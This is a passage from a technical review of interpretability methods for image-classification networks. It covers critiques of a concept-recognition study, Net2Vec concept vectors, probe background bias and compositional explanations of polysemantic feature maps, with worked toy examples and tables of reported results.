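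A permutation test would fairly assess the 0.521 correlation without training another network. Each of several thousand runs would shuffle the 16 accuracies among the classes, repeat the whole threshold search, and record the best correlation. The p-value would be the share of runs whose best correlation reaches 0.521.

Most pairs of thresholds gave a positive correlation for unique concepts, and uniqueness thresholds below 0.7 mostly gave a negative one for misleading concepts, so the pattern is less likely to be a fluke of a single setting. But every setting uses the same 16 accuracies, so any accident in those numbers would affect all of the correlations.

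The positive and negative results are also not fully separate evidence. If the unique and misleading averages varied independently and by similar amounts, the combined score would correlate with accuracy at about (0.454 + 0.528)/√2 = 0.69. The reported 0.521 is no stronger than the correlation for misleading concepts alone. Unless one average varies much more than the other, classes with high scores for unique concepts must tend to have low scores for misleading ones. A single difference between two groups of classes could produce both results.

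### Class difficulty and object size

The classes could be divided into indoor and outdoor scenes. Eleven are indoor, and some of these, such as bedroom and hotel room, are easy to confuse. Floors, ceilings and doors are also most common in indoor scenes.

Suppose the five outdoor classes have an average accuracy of 85% and an average misleading-concept score of 0.25, while the 11 indoor classes average 65% and 0.40. Suppose also that the standard deviations within each group are 10 percentage points and 0.06, and that accuracy and score are uncorrelated within each group. Pooling the groups still gives a correlation of about −0.51, almost the reported value. These numbers are invented, but calculating the correlation for the indoor classes alone would be an easy way to check whether the same thing happens in the real data.

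Object size could have a similar effect. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) shows that the same small error at the edge of an object lowers an overlap score much more when the object is small. If the selected region extends 8 pixels too far on every side, an object 160 pixels square scores 0.83, while one 32 pixels square scores 0.44. The researchers scored each photograph separately, which doesn't remove the penalty for small objects but does reduce the bias towards large objects that comes from pooling pixels over a whole dataset (*Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, 2023).

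A photograph of a snowy mountain may contain little besides mountain, snow and sky. Its average recognition would be high partly because these objects are large, and its simple composition could also make it easy to classify. In an airport terminal, wide floors and ceilings would raise the score for misleading concepts, while the scene could be hard to classify for unrelated reasons.

An untrained AlexNet would also be a useful comparison here. The researchers could run the same search on a network with random weights and correlate its recognition scores with the *trained* network's class accuracies. If the correlations were about the same, they would reflect the photographs and the sizes of the objects in them.

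### Does recognising walls cause errors?

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that they find "evidence that concept recognition impacts decision making", but a correlation across classes can't show that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of error an estimand/claim mismatch, where the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about. Here the claim is about what happens inside the network when it classifies a photograph, but the measurement compares averages for whole classes.

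Recognising a wall wouldn't obviously cause a mistake. If the maps that respond to walls add the same amount to the score of every indoor class, their order doesn't change. A wall can change a correct "office" classification to "bedroom" only if the later layers add more to the score for "bedroom" than for "office". The recognition score contains no information about those layers. A submitted draft of the study acknowledges that later weights may cancel the influence of maps that recognise a concept. Bau and colleagues later tested that influence directly by removing maps from a Places365 network.

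The study found no clear relationship between average recognition across all concepts and classification accuracy. This result is the easiest to accept because it doesn't depend on chosen thresholds for uniqueness or popularity, but its wide interval is also consistent with a fairly strong relationship. The results for unique and misleading concepts are better treated as hypotheses to test on new classes.

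The hypothesis about unique concepts is plausible, since Zhou and colleagues had already found that scene networks devote more maps to objects that help identify scenes. People also seem to rely on such objects. Wiesmann and Võ (2023), in *Disentangling diagnostic object properties for human scene categorization*, showed 64 participants single objects cut out of 240 scene photographs. Participants chose the right scene from 16 categories 73.3% of the time, against 6.25% by chance. Across four experiments, the most important properties of an object were how often it appears in the scene and how specific it is to that scene, which closely match popularity and uniqueness. This supports the choice of those two properties, though the experiments did not examine conv5.

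### Later tests

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison across classes. The same group's later work on ADE20K scenes, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), focuses on labeling neurons. Other researchers have asked related questions about individual maps and photographs.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied the 512 maps in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. They described each map with a combination of ADE20K concepts and measured the network's accuracy on the photographs that activated it. Accuracy tended to be higher for maps that matched their descriptions more closely, as measured by IoU (correlation 0.31, p < 10⁻¹³). Using 512 maps avoids the small-sample problem, but class difficulty could still explain the correlation. For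 example, a map for mountains is active mostly in mountain scenes, which may be easy to classify. In a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60, so a close match to a human description doesn't always go with better performance.

The scene result also depends on the measure and the choice of photographs. In *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) labeled each ResNet-18 map with a single concept and measured accuracy on photographs that contained the concept and activated the map. IoU had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). The share of photographs containing the concept in which the map's active region touches it had a correlation of 0.58. How reliably a map responds to an object may therefore matter more than how well it outlines the object, although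 large objects are also easier to touch by accident.

In *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification*, Guan, Lécué and colleagues (2024) come closer to what the 2017 study needed, because they compare correctly and incorrectly classified photographs. They used ADE20K's annotations and ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, to list each scene's core concepts, such as bed and nightstand for a bedroom. In one version of the test, a ResNet-18 recognised 53.7% of the true scene's core concepts in correctly classified photographs and 47.3% in misclassified ones. But this version counts a concept as recognised if any map overlaps it at all. An object missing from the photograph can't count as recognised, so the gap could arise simply because misclassified bedrooms are less likely to show a bed.

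Guan and colleagues also tested whether the concepts recognised in a misclassified photograph fit the network's wrong answer better than the true scene. Xie and colleagues had planned a similar error analysis as future work. The wrong answer fitted better in 79% of cases with a broad list of core concepts, 51% with a narrower list, and 43% with each scene's top ten concepts. The result depends so much on the choice of list that it is hard to say whether the recognised concepts explain the errors.

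## Learning a weight for every feature map

The greedy search picks new feature maps for every photograph, so it can't show that any fixed set of maps represents "bed". In *Net2Vec*, Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi instead learned one weight per feature map for each concept and tested the weighted sum on images held back from training. The sum usually outlines a concept better than the best single map. It is less certain that the weights capture the concept itself, because they can also reflect things that often appear around it.

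### Segmenting with a weighted sum

The method keeps Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold $T_k$ for each map. At each grid position, a map counts as either active or inactive, and the weights of the active maps are added up:

$$M(x;\mathbf w)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf 1[A_k(x)>T_k]\Big)$$

Here $A_k(x)$ is the response of map $k$ to image $x$, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A position belongs to the concept if $M$ exceeds ½, or exactly when the weighted sum is positive. The weights $\mathbf w$ form the concept vector.

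Using a single map is the special case where $\mathbf w$ is one-hot, with a 1 for that map and 0 for all the others. The sum is then positive exactly where that map is active. Fong and Vedaldi chose the best single map on the training images too, so new images tested both methods in the same way.

The strict threshold limits what any weights can achieve. With 256 conv5 maps, each active at 0.5% of positions, a position has 1.28 active maps on average. If the maps were independent, 28% of positions would have none, and the real share is probably higher because many maps respond to the same things. The weighted sum at those positions is zero, so no choice of weights can mark them as bed.

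### A three-map example

Suppose a layer has a pillow map, a fabric map and a sofa map, and training has given them weights of 2, 1 and −1.5 for "bed". A toy photograph contains a bed of 100 pixels and a sofa of 50:

| Part of the picture | Pixels | Active maps | Weighted sum | Marked as bed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillows | 20 | pillow | 2 | yes |
| Quilt | 50 | fabric | 1 | yes |
| Bed frame | 30 | none | 0 | no |
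| Sofa seat | 40 | fabric, sofa | −0.5 | no |
| Sofa cushion | 10 | pillow, sofa | 0.5 | yes |

The weighted sum covers 70 bed pixels and 10 others, for an IoU of 70/110, or 0.64. The fabric map alone scores 50/140 = 0.36 and the pillow map 20/110 = 0.18. Together, without the sofa map, they score 70/150 = 0.47. The sofa map's negative weight therefore raises the IoU from 0.47 to 0.64, and lowering that weight to −2.5 would also exclude the cushion and raise the IoU to 0.70. The genetic and greedy searches could only include a map or leave it out, so they could not use a map as evidence against a bed.

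### The training loss

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss that rewards high values of $M$ on the object and low values elsewhere:

$$\mathcal L=-\frac1N\sum_x\sum_p\Big[\alpha\,M_p(x)\,L_p(x)+(1-\alpha)\,(1-M_p(x))\,(1-L_p(x))\Big]$$

The sums run over the $N$ training images that contain the concept and over their pixels $p$. The mask value $L_p$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ is 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept covers. If beds cover 20% of an image on average, $\alpha$ is 0.8 and each bed pixel counts four times as much as each pixel outside the bed. Without this correction, learned weights that mark no pixels would score quite well for small objects.

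*Net2Vec* calls its loss a binary cross-entropy but omits the logarithms, whereas a real cross-entropy would use $\log M$ and $\log(1-M)$. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2025), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, point out that without them the loss is no longer convex, so training can get stuck. The problem is worst for pixels that the weights get badly wrong. If $M$ is 0.01 on a bed pixel, the logarithmic loss pushes the weighted sum upwards with a strength of 0.99 (before multiplying by $\alpha$), compared with only 0.0099 for the *Net2Vec* loss.

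The starting weights can therefore affect whether training succeeds. Mikriukov and colleagues used the same loss to fit weights to single images. In one layer of DETR, an object detector, 96.6% of the fits ended with an IoU of 0 when every weight started at 1, but only 1.2% did when every weight started at 0. A low score may mean that training failed even though the layer contains the concept.

The training and test images for segmentation all contain the concept. As in the study by Xie and colleagues, falsely detecting a bed in a photograph without one therefore doesn't lower the IoU, so these IoUs aren't directly comparable with Network Dissection's.

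### Detecting a concept anywhere in the image

Fong and Vedaldi also learned weights for a simpler task, which is to decide whether an image contains the concept at all:

$$f(x;\mathbf w,b)=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_k w_k\,\bar A_k(x)\Big)$$

This version uses each map's average response $\bar A_k(x)$ over the whole grid, without a threshold, and adds a learned constant $b$. Training draws images with and without the concept equally often, and the test set is also balanced, so random guessing would be right half the time. The task needs no pixel masks, so it covers 1,189 Broden concepts, including scenes and textures, while segmentation covers the 682 that have masks.

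### How many maps a concept needs

Fong and Vedaldi tested how many maps a concept needs in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They ranked the maps by the size of their weights, kept only the highest-ranked ones, and learned new weights for those alone. In conv5, segmentation performance peaked at about 8 maps for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification performance levelled off by about 50 maps for most categories, and for scenes it was close to its best with about 15.

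For parts and materials, segmentation got worse when the researchers added maps beyond the peak. Training could have given the extra maps a weight of zero, so the decline must come from unstable training or overfitting. The figure of 8 therefore partly measures how many weights this procedure can learn reliably. The genetic search, which used a different network and a different score, chose about 19 conv5 maps per part. This is another reason not to treat these counts as properties of the concepts.

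The learned weights did at least as well as the best single map for most concepts in every layer:

| Layer | Share of concepts, segmentation | Share of concepts, classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

In conv5, a single map still did better than the learned weights for about a quarter of the segmentation concepts. Most of these concepts either had only 10 to 100 training images, which led to overfitting, or covered less than 1% of the image on average. Tiny objects are hard for this loss because an object that covers 0.5% of the image fills less than one position of the 13 by 13 grid, yet each of its pixels counts 199 times as much as a pixel outside it. In classification, 103 of the 133 failures were concepts that appeared in at most 20 training images.

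These failures are weak evidence that the concepts are localised, because choosing the best single map corresponds to one of the possible weight vectors. Better training or more images might reverse many of them.

### ImageNet and Places365 networks

All the counts and percentages above come from the AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Fong and Vedaldi also compared AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet with the same architectures trained on Places365, and tested five AlexNets trained without human labels. Combining maps multiplied segmentation scores by two to four in the networks trained with labels and by five to six in those trained without them, so the latter seem to spread concepts over more maps.

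Combining maps thus helps in scene classifiers too, but how many maps they need to represent a bed is unknown. The figure of 16 maps per object could be too high for a Places network, since scene training produces more maps that detect whole objects.

Grid size also affects comparisons between designs. GoogLeNet's last layer, which has a 7 by 7 grid, scored below VGG-16's, which has a 14 by 14 grid. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with a 14 by 14 grid scored higher than VGG-16's.

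### Two measures of localisation

*Net2Vec* offers two ways to measure how much a single map contributes to a concept:

$$\text{weight share}=\frac{|w_k|}{\sum_j|w_j|}\qquad\qquad \text{IoU ratio}=\frac{\text{IoU of the best single map}}{\text{IoU of the weighted sum}}$$

A value near 1 on either measure suggests a localised representation. In the toy bedroom, the weight shares are 44% for the pillow map, 33% for the sofa map and 22% for the fabric map. Yet the fabric map is the best single map, with an IoU ratio of 0.36/0.64, or 0.56.

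The weight share can also be low because a layer has redundant maps. If the toy layer had two identical pillow maps with a weight of 1 each, each map's share would drop to 22%, but the mask would stay the same. The IoU ratio avoids this problem and is easier to interpret, although it depends on how well training worked.

In conv5, the maps' positive weights correlated significantly (p < 0.01) with their single-map IoUs for 82% of segmentation concepts. But with 256 maps, a correlation of 0.16 is enough for significance, so the relationship could be weak for many of these concepts.

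### Shared maps and missed images

Neither measure shows whether a map is also used for other concepts. One conv5 map in the ImageNet AlexNet appears to respond to the torsos of farm animals, and it outlines sheep, horses and cows. Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts each map was best for. Some maps were best for dozens of concepts and many for none. Some sharing is inevitable because there are 682 concepts and only 256 conv5 maps, and each concept has a best map even if every map fits it badly.

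Even the best single map for a concept often misses it. For dogs and trains, the best map had an IoU of exactly 0 in many images that contained them, often because no response exceeded the threshold. A total IoU over the dataset doesn't show how common these misses are. Among dog and airplane images with some overlap, the learned weights gave informative masks even for most of the lower-scoring images, while single-map masks became interpretable only for the higher-scoring ones.

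### Concepts with similar weights

Two concepts can be compared by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 if the weights are proportional and 0 if the vectors are at right angles. The nearest neighbours in conv5 of the ImageNet AlexNet depend on the task:

| Concept | Nearest by segmentation weights | Nearest by classification weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | cat (0.81), horse (0.73) | muzzle (0.73), paw (0.65) |
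| House | building (0.77), henhouse (0.62) | path (0.56), dacha (0.54) |
| Wheel | bicycle (0.86), motorbike (0.66) | headlight (0.66), car (0.53) |
| Bedroom | no pixel masks | headboard (0.90), bed (0.85) |

Weights trained for segmentation tend to be similar for things that look alike, while weights trained for classification tend to be similar for things that appear in the same images. The classification weights for "bedroom" are almost the same as those for "headboard", so a classification vector for "headboard" may be largely a bedroom detector. This is a good reason to train with masks when locating objects in a scene network.

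Fong and Vedaldi also added and subtracted vectors. The nearest concept to "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was "sky", which makes sense, but the similarity was only 0.17. That could easily arise by chance, since the closest of 682 random directions in 256 dimensions would typically reach about 0.2. The other examples are similarly suggestive. For instance, "tree" minus "wood" was closest to "plant" (0.36).

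### Finding a concept or learning it

A probe is a classifier trained on a network's internal responses. Good performance from a probe doesn't necessarily show that the network represents the concept. As Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, a photograph already contains enough information to find the concept, because people can find it. A powerful enough probe could learn to recognise beds from a "network" that only copied its input. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum reduces this risk, since the network must then do most of the processing needed to recognise the concept.

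Even a linear probe can learn something other than the concept it is meant to detect. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this on 148 Broden objects in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then trained a second probe to distinguish 50 horseless images that the first had wrongly flagged from other horseless images. Averaged over all the objects, the second probes detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

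The two kinds of probe also had similar weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet". This suggests that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that accompany the object, such as pasture around horses. It doesn't prove that they rely on nothing else, because the first probe was trained on images of horses and was used to select the second probe's training images, which may have included cows and other animals shaped like horses.

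In another test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues kept the object and replaced the background with a random image that didn't contain it. Among probes with one weight per map, as in *Net2Vec*, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 57.1% for those trained on image labels and from 72.8% to 60.7% for those trained on masks. Training with masks made the probe less dependent on the background, but both probes ended up only a little better than chance. Some of the drop may occur because pasting an object onto a new background creates edges and combinations that are rare in the network's training images.

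Masks don't completely remove the background's influence, because the receptive field of a late-layer position extends beyond the object. Schwalbe and colleagues trained *Net2Vec*-style vectors in seven networks and pasted the test objects onto scenes from Places205. Compared with the average over arbitrary backgrounds, the IoU for trains was 23% lower indoors and 33% lower in engine rooms, while the IoU for cats was 8% higher indoors. These changes are relative, so a train IoU of 0.50 would fall to about 0.39 indoors.

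Training on images with pasted backgrounds improved performance on such images with little or no loss on the originals, and one new background per training image was enough. Part of the bias therefore comes from the probe's training images, and researchers can fix that part. A concept vector for "bed" learned only from bedrooms would be an obvious candidate for this training, since the bed and the room almost always appear together.

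### What a weighted sum can't express

Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge that being linear limits their method. The segmentation formula is especially restrictive because it has no constant term. Suppose a bed is present only where the pillow map and the fabric map are both active, and either one alone means something else. To mark the bed, the two weights must have a positive sum, so at least one of them must be positive. The map with that weight would then mark positions even where the other is inactive. Adding a negative constant, like the $b$ in the classification formula, would solve this case.

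More flexible probes could represent more complicated rules, but they would also be better at learning a concept that the layer doesn't encode. A low score from a linear probe could therefore mean either that the layer lacks the concept or that it encodes the concept in a way that a weighted sum can't capture.

### One vector for each image

A single concept vector also assumes that all beds look roughly alike to the network. If close-up cars and distant cars activate different maps, one vector has to compromise between them. Mikriukov and colleagues address this by learning a separate vector for each image, which they call a local concept embedding. For an image $x$ with mask $c$, they find

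$$v_x=\arg\min_v\ \mathcal L\big(P(v;x),c\big),\qquad P(v;x)=\text{resize}\Big(\sum_k v_k A_k(x)\Big)$$

The loss $\mathcal L$ has the same form as in *Net2Vec*, but the maps keep their full values instead of being reduced to active or inactive. Each vector weights the maps to separate the cars in one photograph from that photograph's background.

A high score on that same photograph means little. Schwalbe and colleagues mention grids with as few as 16 by 16 positions and vectors with up to about 500 weights. With 500 weights for 256 positions, a weighted sum can reproduce almost any mask. The greedy search can also overfit to a single photograph.

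Similarities between vectors from different images are more informative, because an accidental fit to one photograph is unlikely to resemble the fit to another. Mikriukov and colleagues grouped the vectors by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups. They also reduced the vectors to two dimensions and described their density with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of two-dimensional map to show how concepts are distributed in EfficientNet, a convolutional classifier.

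### What the clusters contain

Mikriukov and colleagues' main experiments used 19 person, vehicle and animal concepts from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. In two object detectors, DETR and YOLOv5, the vectors for "car" formed groups for near, mid-distance and distant cars. In four ImageNet classifiers, they found only the near and mid-distance groups. They suggest that the distant group may be missing because the classifiers have coarse grids and were trained on object-centred photographs.

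Some groups mixed cars, trucks and buses, partly because the annotations sometimes labelled the same vehicle as both a car and a truck. "Truck" is also a broad category that includes vans, pickups and semi-trailers. A low score for a single "truck" vector could therefore reflect the breadth of the English word as much as how the network represents trucks.

An object's context also affected its vector. The nearest neighbours of a cat beside a monitor were other cats beside monitors or laptops, and people playing baseball were close to people skiing. This helps in finding similar images, but a cluster may therefore represent a typical setting instead of a type of object.

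Mikriukov and colleagues then averaged the local vectors, either over a whole concept or within each cluster, and compared the results with other methods. These are the mean IoUs in the last layer they tested in each network:

| Network | Best single map | 16 largest *Net2Vec* weights | All *Net2Vec* weights | Average of all local vectors | Average within a cluster | Local vector on its own image |
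|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| DETR | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| ViT | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| SWIN | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

A full set of weights scores more than twice as high as a single map in every network, which supports the original *Net2Vec* result. Differences in method and network design may explain why the 16-map column seems to contradict the earlier finding that objects need only about 16 maps. Mikriukov and colleagues set the remaining weights to zero, whereas Fong and Vedaldi learned new weights for the maps they kept. The later networks also have different designs, and two of them, ViT and SWIN, are transformers. The largest weights alone are therefore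 an unreliable guide to how many maps are important.

Averaging within clusters beats averaging over the whole concept in all six networks, as we would expect if concepts have distinct subtypes. The comparison with *Net2Vec* is less fair because the cluster scores come from the best-matching cluster for each image. Choosing that cluster appears to require the correct mask, which *Net2Vec* doesn't use at test time.

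In their 2025 extension, Schwalbe and colleagues found a different ranking. Averaging each concept's local vectors without clustering them gave a mean IoU of 0.48 in late layers, compared with 0.45 for *Net2Vec*. They used a true cross-entropy loss and two other image collections, Pascal VOC and a subset of ImageNet. The simpler photographs may have made the local vectors more alike, so that averaging them lost less information.

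Neither study of local vectors included a network trained on scenes. Fitting local vectors to beds in an AlexNet trained on Places365 would show whether the same maps represent "bed" across different bedrooms, which the greedy search did not answer. The bedrooms would need varied backgrounds, since the vectors could otherwise cluster by type of room.

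## Feature maps that respond to several concepts

A concept vector starts from a concept and assigns weights to the feature maps. The opposite approach starts from one map and looks for the combination of concepts that best describes where it is active. Network Dissection labels each map with a single word, which hides any second meaning. Mu and Andreas replace the word with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which they call a compositional explanation. These formulas can expose polysemantic maps, but they are hard to interpret because a longer formula tends to fit the annotations better whether or not the map has several meanings.

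### Building a formula

Each concept has a mask, and the operators combine masks pixel by pixel. OR keeps the pixels that lie in either mask, AND keeps those in both, and AND NOT keeps those in the first but not the second. The result is another mask, so its IoU with the map's active region can be computed as before. Mu and Andreas use the same 0.5% threshold and look for the formula with the highest IoU.

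In this toy row of ten pixels, a 1 marks a pixel where the map is active or the concept is present:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | IoU with the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| water | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| river | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
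| water OR river | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

"Blue" alone describes the map poorly, but excluding it raises the score because this removes three pixels where the map is inactive and only one where it is active.

Adding a concept with OR follows the same arithmetic as adding a map in the greedy search, except that the map's region is now the fixed target. AND NOT removes pixels, so it helps if those pixels have a ratio of hits to misses below the current score.

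Mu and Andreas use a beam search that starts with the ten best single concepts, joins each of them to every other concept with every operator, and keeps the ten best results. It repeats the joining and selection steps until the formulas reach the maximum length.

### What the formulas look like

Mu and Andreas applied the search to their Places365 ResNet-18, using 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours from ADE20K as concepts. The mean IoU over the last convolutional layer was 0.059 with one concept per map and 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68%. Longer formulas added little.

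The single concept that best matches map 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raises the IoU to 0.17. The formula includes pitches, baseball fields, and tennis, volleyball and badminton courts, and excludes football fields. The label "bullring" is therefore misleading, because the map responds to sports grounds in general.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen maps and judged 40 of them (31%) polysemantic, because they responded to at least some unrelated things. The other 88 fell into three groups:

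- Fifty had formulas made of related words, such as several kinds of tower or several bathroom fixtures.
- Twenty-eight had formulas whose words look unrelated but whose images share a visual pattern. One map's formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and what these have in common is vertical rails, which the annotations don't include.
- Ten responded to a narrower version of an annotated concept, such as water that isn't blue.

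The formulas also separate maps that Network Dissection labels identically. With single concepts, ten maps are labelled "bed" and 15 "pool table", and only 42% of the labels belong to just one map. With three concepts, 97% of the formulas belong to just one map. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence of specialisation, but it is weak because there are billions of three-concept formulas, and even a small difference between two maps can change which formula fits best. The exceptions are more informative. Four maps share the formula "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)", so at least four maps in this layer respond strongly to much the same parts of a bedroom.

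### Weaker responses

ResNet-18's last layer has a 7 by 7 grid, so the top 0.5% of a map's responses are only about one position in every four images. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extends the method to the map's lower responses.

They divide all of a map's non-zero responses into five ranges, from lowest to highest, using k-means, an algorithm that groups similar values, and find a separate three-concept formula for each range. This requires five searches per map, so they use the outlines of the annotated regions to estimate which formulas are worth scoring. In a test on 100 maps, the estimate cut the average number of formulas scored from 39,656 to 129, and the time per map from about an hour to under two minutes.

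The table gives their averages for a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The last column is the share of the network's predictions that changed when they masked the responses in that range:

| Range | Mean IoU | Maps with a default formula | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

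The lowest range has by far the best IoU and the least informative formulas. Most are combinations of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across maps. La Rosa and colleagues found such formulas in every range of untrained networks, so they call them default labels, which the search returns when the responses match no particular concept. The scores are high because the formula and the range both cover large regions. If a formula covers 54% of the pixels and an unrelated range covers 34%, their expected IoU is about 0.26.

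In the higher ranges, the formulas seem meaningful. Many maps respond weakly to general things such as buildings or sky and strongly to more specific objects, and the weaker responses often surround the stronger ones in the image. Map 455 responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activity rises. In map 368, however, the ranges match unrelated concepts, including windmills, closets and amusement parks.

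Following Mu and Andreas, La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 maps and counted a map as polysemantic unless the formulas for all its ranges were related. About 85% were polysemantic, compared with 31% when Mu and Andreas looked only at the strongest responses. Much of the increase could come from checking more formulas. If each of five ranges had an independent 31% chance of showing an unrelated concept, 84% of maps would count as polysemantic. The ranges of one map are hardly independent, and La Rosa and colleagues warn that the judgement is subjective, so I would not read 85% as a measured rate of polysemantic maps.

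The masking results are better evidence that the weaker responses matter. Masking the top 0.5% changed 12.9% of predictions, about as many as masking any of the four higher ranges. Masking the lowest range, where most formulas are defaults, still changed 9.7%. That range may carry information that the annotations don't capture, or masking so many positions may simply disturb the network.

### Finding the best formula

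Beam search keeps only a few formulas at each step and can't return to the ones it dropped. It can therefore miss the best formula if that formula includes a concept that scores poorly at first, as "blue" does in the toy row. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, provide the first algorithm guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU among those built by adding one concept at a time up to a fixed length.

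Combining up to three of the 1,105 concepts with three operators gives about 12 billion possible formulas per map. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that checking them all in Mu and Andreas's setting would take $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations. Their algorithm avoids most of these operations by working out how good a formula could possibly be without building its mask.

It begins by dividing the annotated pixels into *unique* ones, which have exactly one annotation, and *common* ones, which have several. The IoU of a formula $L$ then becomes

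$$\text{IoU}(L)=\frac{I^U+I^C}{|N|+E^U+E^C}$$

where $|N|$ is the number of pixels at which the map is active, $I$ counts the formula's pixels where the map is active, $E$ counts those where it is inactive, and the superscripts stand for unique and common. In the toy row, $|N|$ is 6 and the two water concepts have these counts:

| | $I^U$ | $I^C$ | $E^U$ | $E^C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
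| river | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The split is useful because two concepts can never share a unique pixel. For "water OR river", the unique counts simply add up to 5 and 0. The common counts are less certain, because the two concepts might overlap. Only one common pixel is active, so $I^C$ must be 1. $E^C$ could be as low as 2, if water's inactive pixel were also one of the river's, or as high as 3. The IoU therefore lies between 6/9 and 6/8, or 0.67 and 0.75, and the algorithm knows this without comparing any masks. (It also stores which pairs of concepts never overlap. Water and river are such a pair, so here it could calculate the exact value of 0.67.)

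The same reasoning gives an upper bound for every formula that begins with $L$. The algorithm looks up the most active pixels that the remaining concepts could add in each image $x$, and combines this with the fewest inactive pixels that any extension could have:

$$\text{IoU}_{\max}(L)=\frac{\sum_x I_{\max}(L)_x}{\sum_x \big(|N_x|+E_{\min}(L)_x\big)}$$

If this bound is lower than a score that some other formula is guaranteed to reach, the algorithm drops $L$ and all its extensions. The bound never underestimates, so the algorithm never drops the best formula. On Broden, the algorithm estimated about 128 million formulas per ResNet-18 map but had to compute the exact IoU of only 47 on average. It took 96 minutes per map, about as long as an ordinary beam search. A beam search guided by the same estimates took two minutes.

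On Broden, where annotations often overlap, La Rosa and Gilpin found that beam search returned a non-optimal formula for 9% of maps in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161, all trained on Places365. For those maps, the optimal formula raised the mean IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161.

In DenseNet-161, 27% of the "non-optimal" formulas had the same IoU as the optimal formula and differed only in how they joined the concepts, which leaves about 28% of all maps with a strictly worse formula. One tie was between "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" and "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so both formulas select the same pixels. But the first implies that the map would not respond to a ball pit in a dining room, which nobody has tested.

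Beam search comes close to the maximum, so the small gaps should matter little in studies that compare average IoUs. Interpreting a particular map is harder, because formulas with different concepts can have nearly equal scores. If two such formulas score 0.073 and 0.077, the data give little reason to prefer either, and the guarantee applies only to the fit with these annotations.

### Masks from a segmentation model

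The annotations also limit which words can appear in a formula. For example, no search could have found "vertical rails", because nobody had outlined vertical rails in the photographs. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replace the human masks with masks from an open-vocabulary segmentation model (CAT-Seg in the main experiments), which outlines whatever concepts a user lists. The search then proceeds as before.

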